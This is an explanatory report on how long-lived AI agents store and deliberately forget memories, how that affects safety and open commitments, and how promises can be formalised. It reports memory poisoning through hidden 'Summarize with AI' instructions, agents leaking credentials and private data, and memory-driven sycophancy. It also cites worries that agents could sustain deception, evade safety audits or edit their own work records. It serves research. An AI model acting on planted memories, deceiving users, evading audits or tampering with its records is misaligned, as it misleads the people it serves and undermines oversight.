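# Deliberate forgetting in AI agents that must keep commitments

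## How long-lived agents remember and forget

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and can act for a user, for example by sending an email or paying an invoice, where a chatbot would only draft a reply. Many agents now work for the same person or team for weeks or months, and they keep notes between sessions so that nobody has to explain the same project twice. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant without such notes, which rereads the same introductory file every Monday and retries the same fix that crashed the build on Friday.

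An agent's notes pile up, and old ones become inaccurate or a liability. Designers therefore make agents forget on purpose by deleting, replacing or shortening what they have stored. But some notes record commitments, which are obligations that outlast the turn of conversation in which they arose, such as a promise to send someone a report or a user's instruction never to spend above a limit. Deleting the record of a commitment doesn't cancel the commitment. Whether an agent can forget old memories and still keep its commitments depends on where it stores those memories and what "forgetting" does to them there.

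### Where an agent holds what it knows

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training sets. They hold general knowledge and skills, such as how to read an invoice or what an auditor does. Ordinary use leaves them unchanged, so mentioning a spending limit to the model does not alter them. Chats can still affect the weights slowly, through later training. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models while the user leaves the relevant setting on.

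The context window is the limited amount of text the model can read at once. It contains the operator's instructions, the recent conversation, tool results and any memories the software has fetched. Du compares it to human working memory. Text outside the window can affect the agent's next action only through the model's weights.

The memory store is a set of files or a database outside the model that carries information from one session to the next. The model can't see an entry until software copies it into the context window. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives an example in which a user asks Claude, Anthropic's model, for help with a customer-service ticket. Claude requests a listing of its memory directory, and the developer's application returns the names of two files, one with service guidelines and one with refund policies. Claude then requests the guidelines, the application returns their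 text to the context window, and Claude uses them in its reply. Claude can also request that the application create a file, replace a passage or delete a file. The model only makes requests and the application carries them out, so a developer can refuse a deletion the model requests or delete files without any request from the model.

Du writes the whole cycle as two equations. At step $t$ the agent receives an input $x_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$:

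$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $M_t$ is the memory so far, $R$ is the reading operation that picks out what looks relevant to the input, and $g_t$ stands for the current goals. A second operation, $U$, then updates the memory in the light of what happened:

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

where $o_t$ is feedback from the environment and $r_t$ is any reward-like signal. $U$ may add an entry, merge duplicates, settle a contradiction or delete. The notation is handy for what follows, because an agent can lose something through a change in $\theta$, in $M$ or in $R$, and from the outside these look much the same.

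Products differ in which process writes memories and when. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes them in the background. OpenAI's *Memories* explains that it waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, skips short ones, removes secrets and saves the useful remainder to local files. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, appends observations to a daily note as it works, and a scheduled background pass later promotes some of them into a small core file. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* also explains that the core file loads at the start of every session, within a size limit, while daily notes reach the model only through a search. The model therefore sees a spending limit in the core file every session, but sees one in a daily note only if a person or program searches for it.

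A memory in the context window can steer an agent as well as inform it. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe that a stored preference can silently set the default arguments of a tool call, and that a months-old summary can override fresh evidence because it is retrieved more strongly.

### Six kinds of forgetting

Researchers have studied forgetting much less than recall. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 touch on retrieving memories and 66 on forgetting them. The word "forgetting" covers at least six operations.

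| Kind of forgetting | What sets it off | What survives | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | A timer or an event | Nothing in the store; perhaps the original conversation | Only from a backup or that conversation |
| Decay in ranking | Time since writing or last use | The full record, lower in search results | Yes, with a precise query or renewed use |
| Supersession | A newer fact on the same matter | The new record, and the old one if the system keeps history | Yes, if the system keeps history |
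| Deletion on request | The user or an administrator | Any copies and sources the deletion missed | Usually not by the user |
| Compaction | A session nearing the limit of the context window | A shorter version, plus whatever the agent saved elsewhere | Only if a full transcript exists |
| Unlearning in weights | A developer's decision to alter the model | The rest of the model, and every memory store | Yes, by reloading the earlier weights |

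Expiry is the bluntest method of forgetting. Du groups "expire records older than *d* days" with other hard-coded rules that are predictable and easy to debug, but "blind to context". Expiry can also be gradual. The design in *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (2026) takes a memory through six levels, from the full record through a summary and a bare gist to a "tombstone" that records only that the memory existed. A tombstone might prompt an agent to ask what it has lost, but it would not help the agent work out what it owed or to whom.

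Decay lowers a record's rank in search results without changing its content. The usual formula comes from Hermann Ebbinghaus's nineteenth-century work on human memory. *FSFM* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives it as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $t$ is the time since the memory was last reinforced and $\lambda$ sets the speed of decay. OpenClaw multiplies each search result's relevance by such a factor, with a half-life of 30 days, so a note counts for half as much after a month and a quarter as much after two. The note stays on disk. Ding and colleagues stress that decay therefore cannot satisfy someone who wants information gone, since the right query will still find it. Some designs begin to remove a record once it decays below a threshold, which makes decay a slow form of expiry.

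Supersession marks an old memory as replaced by a newer one. In *What Should an Agent Forget?*, Li and Li (2026) built a version that keeps the original observations unchanged and decides for each question which of them the model may use. Their system assigns every fact to a slot defined by its subject, relation and scope. If Mira moves from Acme to Beryl, the new employer supersedes the old one because both facts belong to the same slot. The fact that Beryl is in Lyon belongs to a different slot, so it remains current. For a question about Mira's current job, the model can use only the fact about Beryl, but for a question about her career, it can also use the one about Acme.

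Both halves of this design earn their keep in the tests. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna, accuracy on 78 questions about changed facts fell from 93.59% to 60.26% when Li and Li left the replaced facts active. When they blocked the route back to older entries, accuracy on a set of 100 questions about conflicting facts fell by 9 points. (The same model family curated the memories, answered and, for the 78 questions, graded, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

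Li and Li also distinguish between leaving a fact out of an answer because it is irrelevant to the question and leaving it out because something has replaced it. The difference matters for commitments because an open promise is irrelevant to nearly everything an agent does in a given week, even though nothing has replaced it.

A memory can be superseded because time has passed, even if the user says nothing new. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a user's planned July trip to Singapore. Once the trip is over, ChatGPT rewrites the memory in the past tense and adds the year.

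Deletion on request covers several different acts in current products. In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a piece of information but leaves the source in place. Saved memories and the chats they came from are deleted separately, so a user who wants the information gone must remove both, along with any file or connected app that contains it. OpenAI may still keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. In the code editor VS Code, asking the agent to forget a memory held in the cloud only downvotes it; Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* directs users to GitHub's settings for permanent deletion. In most of the research systems that *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested, a request to forget changed nothing in the memory store.

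Compaction happens within a session. When the conversation nears the context window's limit, the software replaces earlier parts with a shorter version, usually a summary. This is done to save space, so nobody has decided that any particular sentence should go. Du warns that repeated summaries gradually lose details that rarely come up, including a user's standing prohibitions. The common precaution is to save information elsewhere first. OpenClaw runs an extra turn just before compaction to write unsaved facts into the daily note, and Anthropic recommends its memory tool for information that must survive the summary.

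In unlearning, a developer alters a trained model's weights so that chosen information no longer influences the model. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) distinguishes this from catastrophic forgetting, the accidental loss of old abilities when a network trains on new material. An office worker who tells an agent about a client has no reason to think about the weights unless the provider later trains on the conversation. After that, emptying the agent's memory store would not remove any trace of the conversation from the weights.

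### Expiry rules in current products

According to GitHub's current documentation, its coding assistant, Copilot, deletes a stored fact or preference that has gone unused for 28 days. The timer "may reset" whenever Copilot successfully validates the entry and uses it. Press and product summaries often still give 28 days as the lifetime of a memory, which was accurate when GitHub (2026) announced the feature in January. At that time, memories expired automatically after 28 days to keep stale information out.

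Copilot stores each fact about a codebase with citations to the code that supports it, and validates the fact by comparing those citations with the current code before relying on it. An outdated fact fails this check, so its timer is not reset and it expires. Copilot has no code to compare a user's personal preferences with, so it uses its "best judgment" on whether they still apply.

Codex has a similar rule with a milder effect. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, a memory that goes unused for a set period becomes ineligible for consolidation, the background step that merges raw memories into lasting ones. The period is 30 days by default, and users can set it from 0 to 365 days.

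Both rules measure disuse, which is a better sign than age that a memory is worthless, but still a poor one for memories that are rarely needed. A rule against deleting the customer database may not come up in a quiet month, but it is still binding. OpenAI and Microsoft seem to know this. OpenAI advises Codex users to keep required guidance in documents the team has checked in, and not to treat memories "as the only source for rules that must always apply". Microsoft gives much the same advice for reviewed team requirements. But nothing in the design stops a user from storing a binding rule in expiring memory.

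### Forgetting on purpose and failing to recall

An agent can also act as if it had forgotten something that is still in its store. Du gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?" when the answer is in a log from two sessions ago. A search for text similar to the question may well return something else. With VS Code's local memory files, a mode that Microsoft will retire in February 2027, only the first 200 lines of a user's notes load automatically at the start of each session. Models may also overlook text that is in the context window, since they recall material from the middle of a long context less reliably than material from either end. Codex skips short conversations when saving memories, so a promise made in a two-minute exchange may never be stored.

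An operator can tell these failures apart from deletion by checking whether the entry is still in the store. If it is, the remedy is better search or a fixed place for the entry in the context window. Better search won't help if a policy removed the entry.

Disuse timers, however, can turn a retrieval failure into a permanent loss. Copilot deletes memories that go unused for 28 days, and a memory that search keeps missing counts as unused. Deleting it also removes the record that could have exposed the failure.

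The word "deliberate" also needs some care, because an operator who sets a timer is choosing a rule, and hardly ever the individual memories it will remove. GitHub's stated aim is to stop stale information from lingering, and dropping a build command that no longer works serves that aim. But Copilot can also drop a sound convention because nobody needed it for four weeks, which is a side effect. The timer treats both entries alike because it tracks when an entry was last useful, not whether it is still correct.

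### The office assistant

A hypothetical office assistant follows a simple policy of deleting every memory 30 days after writing it. It stores four memories in its first ten days.

| Stored | Memory | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The user's limit: "no payment above 500 euros without asking me" | Day 31 |
| Day 3 | A promise to Alice: she gets the audited figures once the auditor signs | Day 33 |
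| Day 5 | A client's illness | Day 35 |
| Day 10 | A record that the assistant paid a 480-euro invoice | Day 40 |

The auditor signs on day 47. By then all four memories are gone, and the people they concern are in very different positions.

Alice is worse off. The event she was waiting for has happened, but the assistant no longer has anything that connects it with her. Nobody released the assistant from its promise, which was meant to spare her from having to chase the figures, but she now has to chase them to get them.

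The user has also been worse off since day 31 without knowing it. If a 900-euro invoice arrives, the assistant has no reason to ask before paying it. This may be worse than never having set a limit, because a user who believes the limit holds has less reason to check payments.

The client is better off because, after day 35, the health note can no longer end up in an email to the wrong person or influence an unrelated decision. The assistant might now propose an early meeting to someone who is still recovering, but most clients would probably accept that small drawback.

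Losing the payment record does no harm until someone needs it. If the supplier sends the same invoice again on day 47, the assistant has no note of having paid it. If a colleague asks why 480 euros left the account, the bank statement gives the amount and the date, but not what the assistant was told or why it paid without asking. It did so because the payment was below its 500-euro limit. The limit disappeared nine days before the payment record, so from day 31 to day 40 the assistant could show what it had paid but not that it had been allowed to.

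A rule used in a real product, which deletes a note 30 days after its last use, would change who is harmed. The limit would last longer. If the assistant consulted it before paying on day 10, it would survive until day 40, and each later payment would extend it again. The promise would still vanish on day 33, because the assistant has no occasion to use it between day 3 and day 47. The note about the client's illness might well outlast the promise if the assistant kept using that note whenever it wrote to the client.

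If the agent used OpenClaw's 30-day half-life instead of deleting memories, all four memories would still exist on day 47. In a search, the promise would carry about 36% of its original weight, and the illness, recorded two days later, about 38%. Alice would depend on someone running the right search to find the promise, and anyone could still find the record of the client's illness.

OpenClaw has a separate mechanism for things to be done later, called standing intents. Each intent lasts 90 days by default and can fire up to three times, when an incoming message contains certain words. This would work for Alice on day 47 if the news about the auditor arrived in the expected words, but if the auditor took until day 100, the intent would already have expired.

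Ding and colleagues propose that a stored record should have seven fields besides its content, including who authorised it, whether anyone may revise it, and whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act. They find that most memory systems represent only the content explicitly. The office assistant stores little more than content. Each of its four memories is a line of text with a date, which the 30-day rule uses.

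## Why expiring memories can make an agent safer

In the office-assistant example, expiry protected the client whose illness the assistant had noted. The general argument for expiry on safety grounds has four premises:

1. Content in the memory store can cause harm long after the agent saved it.
2. The risk grows with the amount the agent keeps.
3. Expiry removes enough of the harmful content to make a difference.
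4. No remedy that loses less does as well.

There is good evidence that old memories do harm, and fairly good evidence that the harm increases with the amount of memory. The evidence that expiring memories on a timer removes the harmful ones is much weaker, and for several kinds of harm, a gentler remedy than expiry works better.

### How an old memory does harm

DeChant (2025) set out the general worry in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, before most of the experiments existed. Episodic memory is memory of particular events one took part in, rather than of general facts. For an agent, it is a record of what it did, when and where. DeChant sees four dangers in such a record. An agent may retain things its user would rather it didn't, which a family member, a company or a government could then access. It may reuse an episode it misunderstood. For example, a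 household robot that saw its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour might walk into the neighbour's flat and take some, having missed that the owner asked first. It could keep up a more elaborate deception, because lying over weeks requires a record of what one has done and told people. And it could learn when safety audits tend to happen and evade them.

DeChant cites an experiment on deception in which GPT-4, under pressure to do something illegal in a simulation, deceived about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. But a scratchpad within one task is very different from months of stored episodes, and it may have increased deception simply by giving the model room to plan. The dangers of unwanted retention and misapplied episodes are now much better supported.

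Most of that support concerns ordinary work with no attacker involved. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant in a medical practice that stores notes for months, including some on Patient A's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. When Patient B, who is also diabetic, asks about medication options, the assistant retrieves Patient A's records because they are about diabetes, and copies details from them into its reply. In another example, a coding agent writes a script to check whether a service is running, then saves a note on how to use the script. When a user asks for the check in a later session, the agent follows its note and exposes credentials.

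Summaries can create a falsehood that none of the originals contained. In a third case, an assistant had processed two legitimate emails, one promising Employee A £15,000 in severance pay and the other promising Employee B £25,000. The memory system condensed them into a severance range for European staff. When Employee C asked what to expect, the assistant said £20,000.

Some memories do harm because somebody meant them to. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. A click on the button tries to store a line in the visitor's assistant that tells it to trust the company or to recommend it first. In Microsoft's illustration, a chief financial officer clicks such a button on a blog post and gets biased advice about cloud providers weeks later, with no memory of the click. The officer is invented, but Microsoft reports numerous real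 attempts. (Attempts are not successes, and the count doesn't reveal how many assistants stored the line.)

Stored facts about a user can also make a model too agreeable, or sycophantic. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, with about 90 queries each, and distilled each student's history into a memory profile. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from posts whose writers an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, and measured the share of answers that suggested no fault at all. With a profile in the context window, that share rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The raw conversations, though far longer, raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points. Part of the difference may come from the profile prompt, which included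 an instruction to personalise answers. Neither form of context significantly changed the share for GPT 5.1, and only the raw conversations had an effect for Llama 4 Scout.

A larger test at Meta found a smaller effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to draw out agreement that the facts don't warrant. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user directly before the message raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 6.97 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the effect depends on the profile matching the user.

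The most alarming figures come from *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models with stored memories in their context windows. The median model let an unrelated memory distort its answer, a failure called leakage, in 53% of cases and deferred to the user's stored beliefs in about 97%. Neither figure estimates how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for cases that make models fail and counted a case as a failure if any one of three attempts went wrong. Still, the stored memories clearly cause much of the problem, since leakage fell by a factor of 2 to 12 when the researchers swapped memories between cases at random.

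### Whether more memory means more risk

Counting an agent's mistakes over time cannot by itself show whether memory makes the agent less safe, because the agent's work changes too. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent over 1,867 messages from the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The messages ran from January 2000 to August 2001. The agent's safety violations accumulated, but so did those of an agent with no memory, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive as the collapse approached.

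To solve this, they keep the test messages fixed and vary only the memory. They let an agent process the first $\ell$ interactions of a stream, freeze its memory store so that testing can't change it, and send it 40 test messages, called probes. Then they reset the agent, replay the first $\ell + 200$ interactions, and send the same 40 probes. They also run every probe on an agent with no memory, a baseline they call NullMemory.

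For a memory design $a$ and a probe $x$, they write $U_a(x,\ell)=1$ when memory has induced a violation. This requires three things. A second language model, acting as judge, must find the answer with memory unsafe, for instance because it leaks private information or makes a commitment nobody authorised. The answer without memory must be safe. And the unsafe content must trace back to something the agent retrieved. The violation rate is the average over the set of probes $\mathcal{T}$:

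$$q_a(\ell) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{T}} U_a(x,\ell)$$

Here $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of probes, which is 40. If 14 of them produce memory-induced violations after 2,000 interactions, $q_a(2000)$ is 0.35.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight memory designs on a synthetic medical practice, a synthetic university registrar's office and real Enron mailboxes. On the two synthetic streams, which have about 4,000 interactions each, four designs that search widely through the store reached rates of about 0.3 to 0.5. A short-term buffer, which holds only a fixed number of the latest items, mostly stayed at about 0.1 to 0.2 however long the history grew. Rates on the Enron mailboxes were lower, but they rose in the same way and the designs ranked in the same order.

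The absolute rates are too high, for two reasons. The researchers picked the probes from harmless messages on which at least one design had already failed in a pilot run. Randomly chosen messages produced the same trend but lower rates. The judge also produced false positives. Human annotators checked 855 pairs of answers and confirmed only 81 of the 161 cases the judge had labelled memory-induced, though they found none that it had missed. Halving the reported rates would be a fair rough correction, but the rates for the registrar's office should be cut further, since humans confirmed just 29% of the cases there.

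Al-Tawaha and colleagues reply that these errors raise all the rates equally and so can't produce a rising trend. This is mostly convincing, but the judge wrongly flagged 112 answers written with memory and only 35 written without, so its errors depend on whether memory is present. One of its common mistakes is treating a person's own records as a leak of somebody else's, which could well become more frequent as those records accumulate.

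Their second set of tests doesn't use the judge. It uses OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw, where the agent has access to a user's files and tools. The researchers put unique strings in the files where credentials would be. The agent may read these files, but it commits a violation if one of the strings appears in its reply, in a file it writes or in the log of its tool calls. The agents were given 20 realistic developer tasks, with 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of harmless, unrelated developer notes in memory. The violation rate rose with the length of the notes in all seven combinations of model and platform. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the steepest rise and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest, while GPT-5.4 levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw and reached 0.30 on SecLaw. No agent pointed out the problem. With 20 tasks, a rate of 0.10 means only two failures, so the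 individual curves are rough, but the rise across all seven combinations is stronger evidence than any single curve.

The test lengthened the agent's memory by adding only harmless notes, and the note that led the agent to the credentials stayed the same. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that safety instructions have less effect as other text accumulates, and that routine talk of configurations and services makes credentials look ordinary. If either explanation is right, deleting harmless notes would make an agent safer.

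Results from CIMemories, a privacy benchmark, support the same conclusion. The benchmark adds personal attributes to a model's memory task by task, and an attribute that is appropriate to mention in one task may be inappropriate in another. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators found violation rates of up to 69% in leading models. In *It Takes Two* (2026), Qwen3-4B, a small model, had leaked about 26% of the attributes at least once by the 48th task. This share rises partly because each additional task gives the model another chance to leak.

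Unwarranted agreement doesn't follow this pattern, because a short, accurate profile is worse than a long, cluttered history. In the Meta test, 32,000 tokens of unrelated maths, science and coding questions lowered unwarranted agreement by 1.45 points. Putting the same text between the profile and the user's message cut the profile's effect from 6.97 points to 3.87. The failures in *PersistBench* needed an average of only ten stored memories.

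### What a timer would remove

Few agents aged their memories in 2025, according to *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025). Researchers have since compared ways of forgetting. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) lists a benchmark called FiFA, which covers six forgetting policies meant to protect privacy, and *FSFM*, which reports controlled experiments on a single system. Al-Tawaha and colleagues studied a short-term buffer, which is closely related to expiry, and scored each memory design from 0 to 1 on how much it forgets and how strongly it favours recent items. They did not test an expiry rule or check what the buffer had lost, so any promise or spending limit that dropped out of it would not appear in their results.

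| Design | What happens to old content | Forgetting | Preference for recent items | Violation rate as history grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term buffer | Drops out when the buffer is full | 0.7 | 1.0 | Stays low, about 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Long-term memory | Stays, and search finds it by meaning | 0.1 | 0.0 | Rises markedly |
| Generative Agents | Stays, alongside general reflections | 0.4 | 0.5 | Rises markedly |
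| Self-Controlled Memory | Stays, with a summary of each item | 0.4 | 0.4 | Rises markedly |
| MemTree | Partly gives way to summaries | 0.6 | 0.1 | Rises markedly |

MemTree forgets nearly as much as the buffer and still does badly. It merges old entries into summaries, and a search can find a summary as easily as the original. Discarding a record while keeping its gist therefore seems to give little protection. (Al-Tawaha and colleagues blame summaries in general, but less persuasively. Long-term memory returns only verbatim text and still rises, and Generative Agents, one of their two examples of a design that often returns summaries, scores just 0.15 out of 1 for doing so in their own appendix.)

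The buffer both deletes old items and keeps the model from seeing them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of deleting items from the effect of hiding them. The model would give the same answers if the store kept everything but returned only the latest few items.

Old entries also show little sign of being worse than new ones. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the interactions before replaying them, the upward trend mostly remained, although MemTree's rate dropped substantially. They conclude that the amount of accumulated content matters most, followed by its order. If so, deleting the oldest half of a store should help about as much as deleting a random half. Age would then be a poor guide to which entries are dangerous, though still a convenient rule for keeping the store small.

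A timer also does nothing about a bad entry until the time runs out. The buffer's remaining rate of 0.1 to 0.2 must come from recent items, since it holds no others. In the office example, the client's illness could have leaked on any of the 30 days before deletion, and the coding agent's note about the health check could expose credentials the next morning. A 30-day limit would remove about 92% of the risk over a year if a harmful entry were equally likely to surface on any day. It probably removes much less, because people tend to return to a matter while it is current, which puts most of the chances for a leak within the first month.

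Expiry works better against planted instructions, because it removes them even if no one has noticed them. Deleting memories 30 days after they were written would have removed the hidden recommendation before many of the decisions it was meant to influence. A timer that restarts whenever a memory is used could preserve it, because each question about cloud providers would count as a use. A planted instruction that got onto a list of exempt entries would never expire. Timers based on disuse are just as weak against agreeableness, because an assistant that consults a user's profile in every conversation keeps restarting the profile's timer.

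For stale facts, the results favour a kind of forgetting that doesn't rely on a timer. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that has to choose the right tool for a task when the right tool changes without notice. Each run has 160 tasks and moves from a stable phase to one with slight changes, then a full reversal in which the old choice fails, and finally a return. During the reversal, an agent with append-only memory, which keeps every entry active, succeeded on 21.0% of tasks, while an agent with no memory succeeded on 30.9%. The results were similar (20.3% and 29.8%) when the agent's choices ran as real operations on files. Both versions used deterministic programs in place of the language model, which isolates the effect of the memory but leaves open how well a good model would weigh an old note against a recent failure.

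Zhou and colleagues give a simple condition under which memory is worse than none. Let $\xi$ be the probability that the agent retrieves the stale fact, $\eta$ the probability that it then acts on it, and $b$ the benefit of whatever up-to-date memories it retrieves. Append-only memory produces more errors than no memory when

$$\xi\eta > b$$

If the agent retrieves the stale fact in 80% of cases and follows it in half of those, the other memories have to prevent errors in at least 40% of cases to break even. Better search doesn't help, because the stale fact is still about the right subject.

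Favouring recent entries didn't help either, and left success near 21%. This is probably because the agent stores choices that worked, so until it finds a new choice that works, its newest memory is still an old success. In a separate test, where a language model answered questions about facts that had changed, favouring recent entries scored 51.0%, compared with 58.3% for keeping all entries active.

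Supersession worked much better. TEPA files each entry under a key that identifies its subject, such as a particular user preference, and counts how often later evidence confirms or contradicts it. With $s$ confirmations and $f$ contradictions, the entry's score is

$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

The system removes an entry when this score falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. For example, an entry with one confirmation and five contradictions scores 0.25, so the system removes it. A faster rule also removes an entry if fewer than 34% of its recent outcomes were successes, once it has at least three recent outcomes. Removed entries stay in an archive, where an auditor can read them and the system can restore them. With these rules, success during the reversal was 95.0%, and most of the errors came in the first few tasks after the change. TEPA scored 89.0% on the questions about changed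 facts, but so did a simple rule that replaces an old value with the latest one.

In the tool test, an agent that cleared its memory whenever it detected a failure succeeded on 79.6% of tasks during the reversal. This blunter method is a form of event-triggered expiry, and it achieved most of the gain without identifying which entry was wrong.

When user preferences changed, append-only memory scored 13.8% during the reversal, against 83.7% with no memory. Over the whole run, a fuller version of TEPA, which tries out a new entry before relying on it, differed from no memory by only 0.2 points. Presumably the user's latest feedback was enough to go on, so good memory had little to add.

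TEPA depends on filing entries under the right keys. When 20% of the keys were wrong, its success during the reversal fell to 77.7%. It also did worse than append-only memory on questions that combine several facts (4% against 8%) and on very long histories (0% against 35%), though Zhou and colleagues tested each on at most 100 questions. Supersession requires newer evidence. If a project ends and nobody tells the agent, nothing contradicts the old notes, and a timer may be the only thing that removes them. Nothing contradicts an open promise either, so supersession would keep it, while a timer would delete it.

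### Filtering and other remedies that lose less

An operator could keep every memory and check the ones the agent retrieves. An agent can't misuse a memory it hasn't retrieved, so software can intervene between retrieval and reply. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that does this. It compares the people and details in the request with those in the retrieved items, adds data such as the items' ages and similarity scores, and predicts whether the reply will contain a violation. If it predicts one, the system can drop the suspect items, answer without memory, or send the request for verification. If this works, it would make the agent as safe as expiry does, without deleting any records.

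The monitor caught 97.0% of violations in the medical practice and 98.4% in the registrar's office, but its weak point is false alarms. Al-Tawaha and colleagues report combined scores of 0.692 and 0.573 for recall (the share of violations caught) and precision (the share of warnings that are right). These scores imply a precision of roughly 0.54 and 0.40, so nearly half the warnings in the medical practice and about six in ten in the registrar's office were false. Monitors based on American privacy rules for health and education records had even lower combined scores. The researchers measured how well the monitor predicts violations, but not how well an agent does its job once the warnings take effect.

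Every false alarm could remove a memory the agent needed for that reply, such as the user's spending limit. Cruder filters remove far more of these memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tried passing on only memories whose text was sufficiently similar to the user's query. Raising the threshold from 0 to 60% similarity cut leakage from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. It also raised the rate at which models failed to use a helpful memory from 20% to 97%, which is close to having no memory at all. Using a language model as the filter had smaller effects. Leakage fell from 50% to 31%, failures to use a helpful memory rose from 19% to 27%, and sycophancy hardly changed.

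So filtering does have a drawback, but the loss is temporary because the filtered memory stays in the store and may be retrieved for the next request. An expired memory is unavailable for every later request, including the one it was saved for.

The model can also learn to hold back the right things. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked in 18% of the *PersistBench* cases and failed to use a helpful memory in only 2%, while GPT-4o leaked in 13% and failed to use a helpful one in 53%. A model can evidently avoid most leaks and still use helpful memories, although Opus 4.5 deferred to the user's beliefs in 87.5% of the sycophancy cases. Training can reduce leaks further. The method in *It Takes Two* kept them below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with 26% for the untrained model. An office that rents its model from a provider usually can't retrain it, but it can follow an easier suggestion from Bhattacharjee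 and colleagues and leave the user's profile out of the context window when a task calls for factual correction.

A system can keep a stale fact and label it as old. *TEM* (2026) marks a fact as historical as soon as a later session supplies a new value. The label stays on even if a search misses the new value, so that the old value isn't mistaken for the current one. But labels only help if the rest of the system uses them. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested mem0, a memory system for agents, with pairs of company rules in which the new rule forbids what the old one allowed. In one set-up, mem0 put an expiry marker on the old rule, but its search still returned the rule. Deleting the rule would have prevented this.

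Filters and labels also don't protect against people who read the store directly. They only control what reaches the model, so a thief, an employer or a government agency with access to the files can still read everything in them. DeChant worries about these commercial and governmental intrusions, and only removing the content protects against them. Expiry does this, and its advantage is greatest for sensitive details that nobody will need again, like the client's illness.

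DeChant's own remedy is deletion by the user rather than by a timer. He proposes that people should be able to read an agent's memories, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system. The agent itself should not be able to edit them, because an agent whose reward depends on its own report of its work might find it easier to change the record than to do the work. A timer set by the operator is compatible with that rule, since the agent doesn't choose what gets deleted. But DeChant also values memories for monitoring an agent and explaining what it did. A user deciding whether to delete an episode can weigh its value for those purposes against the privacy gained, whereas a timer deletes the records of the client's illness and the 480-euro payment by the same rule.

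## What a promise is and what ends it

On day 33, the office assistant's timer deletes the note saying that Alice gets the audited figures once the auditor signs. Whether Alice still has a claim to the figures depends on what a promise is. Computer scientists had a workable answer long before conversational language models existed, because they wanted programs from different makers to do business with one another.

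### The parts of a promise

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, treats a commitment as a relation between a debtor, who makes it, a creditor, who receives it, and a state of affairs the debtor must bring about. He also includes the group in which they interact, because its rules settle disputes between them. Singh leaves out time to keep the logic simple. Fornara and Colombetti (2002), in *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language*, add it by giving one time interval to the promised action and another to the condition that triggers it. They returned to the scheme in *A commitment-based approach to agent communication* (2004).

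Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, who study promises made by language models, combine these pieces:

$$c = \langle x, y, \varphi, \alpha, \rho, \delta \rangle$$

The debtor $x$ owes the creditor $y$ the action $\alpha$ once the condition $\varphi$ holds, within the time window $\delta$, unless a release $\rho$ ends the obligation.

| Part | In the promise to Alice |
|---|---|
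| Debtor | The office assistant, or whoever answers for it |
| Creditor | Alice |
| Condition | The auditor has signed |
| Action | Send Alice the audited figures |
| Time window | None stated |
| Release | Alice, or someone she authorises, says she no longer needs them |

The missing time window matters because, in Fornara and Colombetti's scheme, a promise to do something within an interval counts as violated only when the interval runs out. If the interval has no end, the promise can never be violated. An assistant that forgot Alice would owe her the figures indefinitely, and software that searched for violated promises would not detect the lapse. Any person would take the promise to mean "within a day or two of the signature", but someone has to write that deadline down for a program.

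Fornara and Colombetti (2003), in *Defining Interaction Protocols using a Commitment-based Agent Communication Language*, define promising as an act that creates a commitment and marks it as pending. The definition doesn't mention what the debtor believes or intends, so it can be applied to a language model without settling whether the model meant what it wrote. If the assistant tells Alice "I'll send you the figures", and people in that office normally treat such words as a promise, the assistant is now committed to sending them.

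### Promises and intentions

Older AI research used "commitment" differently, to mean a single agent's attachment to a belief or a course of action, according to Singh in *Commitments for MAS*. The classic treatment, Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), bases its theory of intention on the persistent goal. According to the summary in *Cohen and Levesque*, an agent with a persistent goal wants something to become true, believes it isn't true yet, and gives up only once it believes the goal has been achieved or never will be.

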